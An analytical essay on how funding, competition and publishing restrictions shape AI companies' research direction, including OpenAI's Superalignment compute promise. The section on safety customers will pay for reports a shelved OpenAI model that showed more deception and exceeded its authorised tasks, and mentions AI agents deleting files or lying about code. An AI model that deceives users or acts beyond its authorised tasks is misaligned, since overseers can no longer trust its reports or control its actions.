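With no sales to examine, investors rely heavily on the founders' records. JNS describes Sutskever as the main reason investors were putting $2 billion into SSI in 2025, and Observer's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation* (2025) attributes much of the confidence in Thinking Machines to Murati's reputation. This reliance on reputation gives a few famous researchers unusual freedom but does little for unknown scientists with equally good ideas.

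The same people also back one another's ventures. LeCun and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton are among more than 200 people who invested in Discovery Loop, and Vinyals has joined LeCun's new venture fund. Their backing is informative because they understand the research. But if one of these companies fails badly, investors may lose confidence in several of them.

Investors can accept what James Cham, a venture capitalist who has not invested in SSI, called "super-high risk" because the possible reward is so large. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.9 trillion at its price on 1 December, while SSI's last reported valuation was $32 billion. A 2% chance of SSI becoming as valuable as Anthropic would justify that valuation, ignoring the wait and the new shares SSI would have to issue.

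Money was also plentiful, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's research suggests that this makes investors more willing to fund radical projects. American startups raised $162.8 billion in the first half of 2025, nearly 76% more than a year earlier, and AI companies accounted for about 64% of deal value.

Finally, investors may get some money back even if the research never works, because larger companies will pay for the team. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer and part of the team from the chatbot startup Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, it hired his co-founder Daniel Gross instead.

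A likely buyer can raise the value of Project B. With a 15% chance each year of failing to refinance, the project was worth −34. If another company would pay 80 for the team whenever refinancing failed, the project would be worth about +6. An investor might then fund it without believing it would survive for seven years.

The buyer also takes a risk. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, about two years after the Character.ai deal.

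### What a downturn would do

These reasons for patience depend partly on the market. If Anthropic's value halved, SSI would need more than a 3% chance of matching it to justify its $32 billion valuation. Venture funds would have less money to invest, and large companies would probably offer less for struggling teams. If the buyer in the example paid only 40, Project B would be worth about −14, before allowing for a higher risk of losing its funding.

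In a downturn, the companies that have just raised money would have some time. If Discovery Loop spent $400 million a year, its cash would last three years, two short of the five that Dean recommends. SSI has more money but plans to increase its computing power tenfold, which could use up that money quickly. The company would have been safer when it had 20 employees and was testing ideas on a small scale.

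A slump in AI spending could weaken Nvidia's support at the same time as other investors'. Nvidia can invest in its customers because demand for its chips is high, and a slump would reduce both its income and its reason to secure new customers. Thinking Machines could then try to sell more of its existing service, but a company without a product would have to develop one quickly, find a buyer or close.

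Alphabet would be one of the more likely buyers because it has large cash reserves and already owns shares in SSI and Discovery Loop. If a downturn lasted long enough, Dean's team could end up working for Google again.

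## What the companies publish

Outsiders can use published papers to study what AI developers work on, since they cannot see how the companies divide their chips. Each paper has a date, a topic and a list of authors with their employers, so a large collection should show whether a company is moving from long-term research towards work it can sell soon. This method worked better when companies published most of their research, because many now hold back whatever might help a competitor.

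### Measuring variety

Researchers often start with a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to appear together and scores each paper on the resulting topics. A paper that mentions "ads", "click" and "revenue" would score highly on an advertising topic. They then add up the scores for each company or university and calculate how varied its work is.

Suppose laboratory X divides its papers equally between chatbots and translation, and laboratory Y divides its papers equally between chatbots and symbolic logic. Both get the same score on a measure of balance, which depends only on how evenly a laboratory spreads its papers across its topics. The Rao-Stirling index also depends on how different the topics are. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, then adds up the results. If the distance is 0.2 for chatbots and translation and 0.9 for chatbots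 and logic, X scores 0.05 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2) and Y scores 0.225. If Y cut logic to a tenth of its papers, its score would fall to 0.081. Weitzman's measure does not depend on the shares, so Y's score on it would stay the same as long as Y still published on logic.

All of these measure variety, not horizon. A laboratory with a hundred unrelated six-month projects would score very well.

### Whether company research is narrower

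Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (*A narrowing of AI research?*, 2020) applied these measures to the AI papers in an archive of 1.84 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). They sorted the AI papers into more than 550 topics. Variety rose after 2012, as deep learning (training large neural networks on data) spread to new uses, but levelled off from 2017 on two of the three measures.

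Klinger and colleagues compared companies' papers with everyone else's by repeatedly drawing random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. The papers with a company author were less varied on every measure. Companies wrote relatively more about advertising, recommendation systems and graphics chips, and less about health, law and older kinds of AI.

The difference is less clear for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 companies, universities and other institutions, adjusting for how many papers each published. Companies' research was narrower in 15 of the 18 estimates, but only five of those differences were statistically significant. Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest, but so were MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, and the margins of error for single organisations were very wide. If Nelson's argument is right, companies with businesses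 as broad as Google's and Microsoft's should do more varied research.

Narrow research can still be long-term. Companies specialised in reinforcement learning, among other topics, and in those years it led to DeepMind's Go program and OpenAI's robot hand, neither of which was a product. Narrow research can also be original. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study of AI conference papers, which found that those by industrial teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited.

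Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson documented in 2023 that companies were also gaining on universities in almost everything else AI research needs. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gives their main figures.

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI PhDs hired | 21% (2004) | Nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
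| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Companies built nearly all of the largest models but helped write well under half of the papers. Counting papers would therefore have understated how much of the most expensive research took place inside companies, even before the recent restrictions on publishing.

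### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compared

These studies compare companies with universities, but testing the claim about integration requires comparing different kinds of company. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the numbers. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. If OpenAI employed half of a paper's authors, it got credit for half a paper.

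| | Kind | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | Integrated | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | Integrated | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | Integrated | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | Independent | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | Independent | 62 | 131 |
| Six universities | – | 3,578 | 22 |

Google published about 15 times as many papers as OpenAI or Anthropic. The figures don't adjust for the number of researchers, and they cover the whole of Google, including any teams that were improving search or advertising, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that a rich parent company allows more research. Meta's total is too low because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from its website.

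Small gaps in the data can greatly change the results. The citation count appears to omit one OpenAI paper, on training models to follow instructions, that had about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. The database that supplied most of the papers contained none from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues took those from the company's website. A count based on the database alone would have missed the interpretability research that Anthropic has pursued since 2021.

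Most independent AI companies publish very little. In July 2026, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues posted a study of 317 AI startups valued at more than $1 billion. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of them had never led a paper. OpenAI accounted for 39.4% of the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers. A startup's valuation barely correlated with how many papers it published, so investors don't seem to reward publishing.

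According to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, the study left out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer because peer review is slow. The study therefore shows that startups make little use of journals and preprints, but not that they do little research.

### Which safety topics companies study

Strauss and colleagues used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. These made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Universities paid much more attention to ethics and bias.

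A separate keyword search found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of the risks that arise when people use AI in the real world. The universities published 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but nearly seven times as many on misinformation and about six times as many on medical settings.

Hallucinations and other errors were an exception. Companies published 24 papers on these and universities 28, but the topic made up about twice as large a share of the companies' work. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts or writes faulty code, and they may stop paying for it, so profit could explain why companies study this risk more than the others. The numbers are small, though, and the keywords were crude. For example, the search for medical papers looked only for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance".

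The neglected topics, such as misinformation and bias, are problems with products people already use, while some alignment research concerns more capable models that nobody has built yet. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief that the greatest danger comes from future AI acting on its own. The two motives can also lead to the same research. For example, OpenAI's paper on following instructions was alignment work that also helped turn language models into products.

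### Tighter rules on publishing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several people's approval, and managers could hold a paper back for up to six months.

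ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked papers that contained sensitive information about Gemini or made it look worse than its competitors. DeepMind also blocked some papers that described weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. One scientist called being unable to publish "a career killer", and some researchers left because of the rules.

DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that the company said it was balancing its commitment to research with its strategic and competitive interests. The article also mentions growing investor pressure on Google to regain its lead in AI. That pressure came well before Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative, so investors can put pressure on a company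 that doesn't need their money.

Meta introduced an extra review for papers from its FAIR laboratory later that year. The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reports that Meta wanted FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. In September, two months before announcing his departure, Yann LeCun told colleagues that perhaps he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist.

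In 2015, OpenAI promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, later came to think that open-sourcing AI was unwise. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites other observers who say OpenAI became secretive around the time its models became economically useful. OpenAI has since become less open about the models it sells, and its score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates companies on how much they disclose, fell from 49 in 2024 to 35.

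Companies have also tried to limit what others publish. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Reuters found Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over outside evaluators' findings because they were worried about trade secrets.

Both independent developers and integrated firms therefore often keep their research secret. Nur Ahmed, one of the researchers behind the 2023 figures on industry, said that drug companies can patent the findings they publish, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosing theirs. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, cited the Transformer as a warning. Google patented parts of the design, but nobody pays Google to use it. This is the problem Arrow identified with selling information, and publishing a method makes it worse.

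### Why fewer papers may not mean less research

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was steepest at Google. They suggest that DeepMind may have deliberately published less, and that it had also changed from a pure research laboratory into one that builds Gemini. Only the second explanation would mean less long-term research. Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published fewer papers, although they had no comparable product to protect, so gaps in the database may account for part of the fall everywhere.

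Delaying publication can by itself make a laboratory's research output appear to collapse. Suppose a laboratory finishes 100 papers a year at a steady pace and, from January, holds each one back for six months. It will publish nothing until July and only 50 papers that year, then 100 again the next year. A fall that soon reverses is therefore a sign of delay. A lasting fall could mean either that the company is blocking papers or that it is doing less research, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of papers alone.

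The topics of the remaining papers can mislead too. Suppose a company writes 60 papers on work it can sell soon and 40 on slower research. If it publishes them all, 40% of its papers are about slower research. If it withholds half of the first group, the figure rises to 57%, even though its research hasn't changed. Published papers can also understate slower research. If DeepMind solved continual learning, the method would be worth a great deal, and DeepMind might then stop publishing papers on it.

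Klinger and colleagues knew that their data might omit work that companies chose not to disclose. They expected most of that work to be applied research, so its absence would make the companies' research look more varied than it was. That assumption was probably fair in 2020, but it is harder to defend now that a better training method can be a company's most valuable asset.

A company can keep publishing widely with academics while withholding the methods behind its main models, so papers written with universities are a poor guide to what it does not disclose. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the share of papers involving industry had risen in most of the five AI subfields it examined. Google Research was the most frequent industry partner in computer vision, with 950 collaborations, and in language processing, with 808.

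Other evidence can sometimes settle a particular case, as job moves did for the AlphaFold team. Researchers who leave a company may publish similar work elsewhere, and a delayed paper may mention when its experiments took place. But this evidence shows only whether some work on a subject continued, not what share of the company's chips it received.

### Profit pressure or a method that works

A company may concentrate on language models because investors want revenue, or because language models work better than the alternatives. Either way, it will publish more about language models and less about other topics.

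Universities have no shareholders, so they offer a partial check on whether profit pressure explains companies' move towards deep learning. If universities have made the same move, profit pressure cannot be the whole explanation. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divided AI research into 150 topics and found that 45 had become more popular and 34 less popular. It suggests that the rise of deep learning may have overshadowed other subjects, which fits the idea that researchers everywhere are following a successful method.

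Universities are not fully independent of companies, however. About 60% of the company papers that Klinger and colleagues studied had a university co-author, and papers involving companies received about twice as many citations as others. Companies also hire many of the academics who might have tried something different. Schneier's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a 2025 paper which found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than average researchers ten years into theirs. Company influence, as well as the success of deep learning, could therefore make university research more like company research.

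A subject's share of papers can shrink even if researchers haven't abandoned it. Purely theoretical papers fell from 10% of the total at five leading AI conferences in 2014 to 6% in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). The number of these papers did not fall, but other kinds of research grew faster.

None of these studies can separate the effect of profit pressure from the effect of language models working better than other approaches. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, not causal. Strauss and colleagues infer companies' motives largely from the topics the companies choose, and other motives could lead to the same choices.

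Comparing developers that differ in how badly they need money would be a better test, but published papers are a poor basis for it. OpenAI and Google changed their publishing rules at different times, so a difference in their papers could reflect what they chose to keep secret instead of what they researched. Internal project records would avoid this problem, and a company could release them after several years, when competitors would have little to learn from them.

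## Risks of each pattern

If several AI developers all build language models, they may all be wrong about the same thing, even if each chooses sensibly and has enough money.

### Several companies making the same bet

Suppose two companies want to build a model that keeps learning. Method A works with probability 0.6 and method B with probability 0.3, independently of each other. A company that succeeds alone wins a prize of 1, and if both succeed, they share it. If both companies choose A, they succeed or fail together, because the only uncertainty is whether the method works.

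| Choice | First company expects | Second company expects | Chance that something works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 60% |
| First chooses A, second chooses B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 72% |

The second company would lose 0.09 by switching to B, so both stay with A. A single owner of both teams would collect the whole prize whichever team won, so it would put one team on A and the other on B, raising its chance of success to 72%.

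Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, found the same bias in a more general model. Society needs only one good solution, whoever finds it, but each company wants to be the winner. A company that tries something different raises its rival's chance of winning alone (from 0.30 to 0.51 in the example). It has no reason to count that benefit, so competing companies choose projects that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin thought academics did the same, since the first to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit.

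The companies in the example are under no profit pressure, so giving one of them a rich parent company would not change its choice. They also don't value similarity for its own sake, a point that *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) makes about a related model. The second company would switch to B if B had more than about a 43% chance of working. Companies crowd together only when the alternative looks clearly worse, and a replacement for language models may look that way to a company that already sells them.

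The number of rivals also affects which project a company chooses. If four companies all chose A, each would expect 0.15, so one could gain by switching to B, where it would expect 0.165. *The road not taken*, a later study of research competition, similarly finds that fiercer competition increases the variety of projects and that a merger reduces it, although there can be exceptions when the merged company becomes more efficient. A single owner therefore will not always pursue a wider variety of projects than competitors would.

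By this arithmetic, at least one of the five frontier developers should have bet mainly on something other than language models, but none has. One reason may be that the alternatives would take longer; the example doesn't include this difference in time. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) shows that companies race towards discoveries that are easy but less valuable.

Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, give a simple version of the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow discovery is worth 100 after one year, a quick one is worth 50 today, and whichever comes first makes the other worthless. At a 10% discount rate, the slow discovery is worth about 91 today, so a company without rivals would wait. Two companies that both waited would expect only about 45 each, and either could do better by taking the 50 now.

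The pandemic provides some evidence of this, because companies could work on valuable vaccines that were slow to develop or on quicker treatments. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, estimate that 74% more companies would have worked on COVID-19 vaccines in the first half of 2020 if a planner had allocated research for society's benefit. Racing explains only a small part of that gap. Most of it would have disappeared if companies could have collected the full social value of their inventions.

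The model also predicts that racing gets worse when a field becomes more lucrative and attracts more companies. This complicates the encouraging evidence on startups in "hot" markets, because plentiful money may help a new laboratory begin unusual research while more competitors give it a reason to finish something quickly. Large companies may resist this pressure better. Bryan and colleagues note that, in an extension of their model, firms with more research capacity are less drawn to quick, low-value projects. This is one theoretical reason, independent of funding source, to expect more patience from Google than from a startup.

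### When duplication helps

Putting a second team on the same method can raise the chance of success. In the first example it added nothing, because A either worked for everybody or for nobody. Suppose instead that A has a 75% chance of being sound and that, if it is, each team has an independent 80% chance of getting it to work. One team then has a 60% chance of success, and two teams have a 72% chance, the same as if one team worked on A and the other on B. If A were any more likely to be sound, with one team's overall chance still at 60%, it would be better to put both teams on A.

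Duplication is therefore most useful when researchers agree that an idea is sound but find it hard to carry out. Large training runs are probably an example, since small engineering decisions can ruin them. Duplication is less useful for questions like whether language models can ever learn continually, because every team may hit the same obstacle.

Google closely resembled the single owner in the example until it merged its two AI laboratories in 2023. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that concentrating on one project can be right when research benefits enough from scale. In the example, Google should merge its teams if together they could raise A's chance of success above 72%.

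Some duplication is waste. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, point out that companies benefit when competitors work in the wrong direction, so they keep their dead ends secret. If five developers each spend $100 million discovering that the same idea fails in large models, they have spent $500 million to learn one fact. The tighter publishing rules at Google and Meta probably make such duplication more common, although researchers who change employers take some knowledge of failures with them.

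### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

Safety research is easy to neglect because much of its benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on research that would prevent $100 million of harm. If only $5 million of that harm would have fallen on the company or its customers, the company would lose money on the research.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human, then use it to work out how to align more powerful systems. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

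OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed the team's budget every quarter, like any other team's, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

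The promise was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered only computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and the team got 5 a year, its share would have fallen to just over 1% once OpenAI had 400 units. But Kahn's sources all said the team received far less than 20% even of the 2023 amount.

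The sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Several thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, and he stopped working at OpenAI after Altman's return. The fight over control of the company may therefore have contributed as much to the decline as the need for revenue did.

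When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more safety researchers had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

OpenAI continued to do safety research. Goldman and Kahn (2024) report that it folded the team's work into its wider research. Altman and Greg Brockman said that OpenAI would rely on a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn describes this as a shift from theoretical work on future systems to testing models already in development. Such testing might be a better way to do safety research, but it is also the easiest kind to fit into a product schedule.

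The episode is good evidence that a developer under profit pressure can break a promise to fund long-term work. It doesn't show that Google would have kept the same promise. DeepMind has not said how much computing power it gives to comparable research, and no leak has revealed the amount. Anthropic, which also depended on investors, has kept its interpretability research going since 2021, so outside funding alone does not prevent safety research.

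### Safety that customers will pay for

Profit can also encourage safety work. A business that lets an AI agent edit its software does not want the agent to delete files or lie about whether the code works. A developer can make money by solving either problem, as it can by solving hallucinations.

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

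OpenAI shelved a model while it was using up cash quickly and preparing to go public, so profit pressure does not always override safety. But OpenAI may have lost little by shelving it, because GPT-6.2 was ready by mid-November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, particularly for businesses, so OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial reasons not to release it.

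The Superalignment team worked instead on controlling systems that people could no longer supervise. No customer had such a system, so none could complain about its failures. OpenAI's record fits a simple economic account in which companies fix the failures their customers would notice and spend much less on failures that lie in the future or would mostly harm other people.

The two kinds of work still depend on each other. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra only because someone had developed tests that revealed the problem. As models get better at deception, good tests may require the slow research that customers do not ask for. A company that neglects this research could keep a strict rule against releasing unsafe models while gradually losing its ability to recognise them.

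### A supplier that is also a rival and an investor

Independent developers have no parent company but can still depend on a larger company. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and all three cloud companies also build their own AI models.

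The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) omits names from many of its findings to protect trade secrets, but it shows several ways a supplier could affect a developer's research without ordering the developer to stop a project.

The supplier can learn the developer's methods, which is an example of Arrow's problem of leaking information, and the contract itself may allow it. Some agreements gave cloud companies access to the developers' intellectual property. At least one let the partners place engineers in each other's teams, and at least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. A document from one of the companies described the risk that a cloud partner would end up "cloning" the developer's research.

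Hardware can influence research too. Developers test their suppliers' chips and give feedback, which helps suppliers design chips for the developers' current methods. Switching suppliers may then require rewriting software. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. When switching is slow, a developer has a reason to prefer research that runs well on the chips it already uses.

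A partnership can also reduce the supplier's own research. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. If they had otherwise planned a different approach, the partnership meant that only one of the two approaches was funded. Another company saw its partnership as a step toward building competitive models itself, so a partnership can instead increase the supplier's research.

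The supplier's incentives are also mixed. Suppose a cloud company owns a tenth of a developer whose next discovery would be worth 100 but would cost the cloud company's own products 30. The cloud company would gain 10 and lose 30, so it would prefer the research to fail. If success also led the developer to rent more chips, and the cloud company made a profit of 25 on them, the cloud company would come out 5 ahead and would want the research to succeed.

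In return, developers got money, large discounts and technical help. One cloud company noted that it could resell the computing equipment or use it internally if its partner ran out of money. That made building the equipment for a young company less risky, so being a supplier probably made the cloud company more willing to invest.

The FTC's staff did not measure any effect on research or competition, and their documents go only to September 2024. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) supported publishing the report but called its discussion of possible consequences speculation, and advised readers to skip that discussion or treat it with great scepticism. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025) still described the report's significance as uncertain. The contract terms are solid evidence of what suppliers *could*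 do, but they do not show that any supplier has changed the direction of a developer's research.

These worries are weaker for Anthropic now that it has several large suppliers and enough cash and revenue to bargain, although Google, Amazon and SpaceX build competing models. A startup that needs chips has much less protection. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing power and could not sign long contracts.

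### Staying too long or stopping too soon

Patience can keep a bad research programme going as well as a good one. Bardsley's *The optimal management of research portfolios* argues that risky research is harder to monitor than safe research. When a risky project fails, the manager may not know whether the researchers had bad luck, worked poorly or chose the wrong problem. Bardsley therefore recommends a balanced set of projects and more caution than an ordinary cost–benefit calculation would suggest.

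A company that gives researchers academic freedom, as Meta did at first with FAIR, may get more original ideas but finds it harder to redirect people whose ideas are not working. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, describe the choice between universities and companies as one between giving scientists creative control and keeping research focused. They think academic freedom can be indispensable for early-stage research.

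Researchers cannot easily dismiss a loss of revenue. Programmers soon stop paying for a coding tool that writes bad code, so its developer learns of the mistake within weeks. Google felt less of this pressure when it fell behind in coding because it had advertising income.

Sales are much less informative about slow research. Suppose a company has spent 20 on the first year of Project B and must now spend another 80 for a chance of receiving 2,000 six years later. At a 10% discount rate, continuing is worthwhile if that chance is above about 7%. The chance was 20% at the start, so a lack of customers should end the project only if it is strong evidence of failure. After one year it is not, because nobody expected customers by then.

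Strong sales can also hide a mistake. The success of chatbots shows that people want today's language models, but it is weak evidence that the same design will lead to a model that learns continually. If it doesn't, OpenAI and Anthropic might find out later than a company with no sales, because their revenue would keep rising in the meantime. Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* makes a related argument about whole industries. Companies favour technologies that pay now over ones that will be useful later, partly because further inventions may replace the later technology before its inventor earns much from it.

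An early scientific test, such as the CASP competition for AlphaFold, reduces both dangers. Without one, a patient company has to rely on the judgement of people who may have spent years on the idea, and an impatient company will probably judge the programme by its revenue and drop it.

### Would slower commercial research be safer?

Slowing down could mean releasing new models less often or spending more on research that takes years, and the two would affect safety differently.

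The case for fewer releases is that they would leave more time for testing. A company that expects a rival to launch next month has a reason to shorten its tests, yet tests can find serious problems shortly before a planned release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety researchers would also have longer to study each model before a more capable one replaced it.

Dasgupta and Maskin offer a separate reason to think that competition makes research too fast. A company may spend heavily to avoid losing a race even when its rival would probably have made the discovery anyway. The extra spending is worth more to the company than to society. But their model assumes that the winner collects the full benefit of its discovery. Nelson argues that much of the benefit goes to other people, which suggests that research is too slow, so one cannot tell from economic theory alone whether AI research is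 too fast or too slow. Neither argument includes the possibility that the discovery itself is dangerous.

The argument against releasing models less often is that people learn from using AI. If a company releases small improvements often, its users may find a failure while the model is still too weak to do much damage. If it waits years and then releases something far more capable, it may discover many problems at once. Sutskever gave a similar reason for reconsidering SSI's plan to release nothing before superintelligence.

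Longer-term research is not necessarily safer either. Continual learning, for example, would let a model change after its safety tests. OpenAI's automated researcher, another long-term project, could speed up dangerous research as well as useful research. A company that only improved its existing chatbot might be less dangerous than one that succeeded in building something new.

Whether slower commercial research would reduce risk depends largely on whether safety research would slow down too. Suppose a dangerous kind of model is three years away and learning to control it will take four. Halving the speed of commercial research would delay the model to year six, so safety researchers working at their current pace would finish two years before it arrived. But they need advanced models to study, and revenue pays for some of their work. If their progress also halved, they would need eight years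 and finish two years after the model arrived. The Superalignment plan depended on a capable automated researcher, so slower commercial progress could have delayed it.

A company that slows down alone can avoid causing harm itself, but it may do little to delay a technology that its rivals are also building. In the two-method example, if both companies are working on A and one of them stops, the chance that somebody makes A work is still 60%. Similarly, Google's caution over LaMDA did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT.

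Developers could slow down together, though competition law may prevent this. Bryan and colleagues suggest exempting joint research ventures from antitrust rules, because partners have less reason to race each other. A joint venture could give a slow programme more time and share its failures among the members. It would also give one committee control over research that several companies now direct separately. If the committee chose one method, nobody might be left working on the alternatives.
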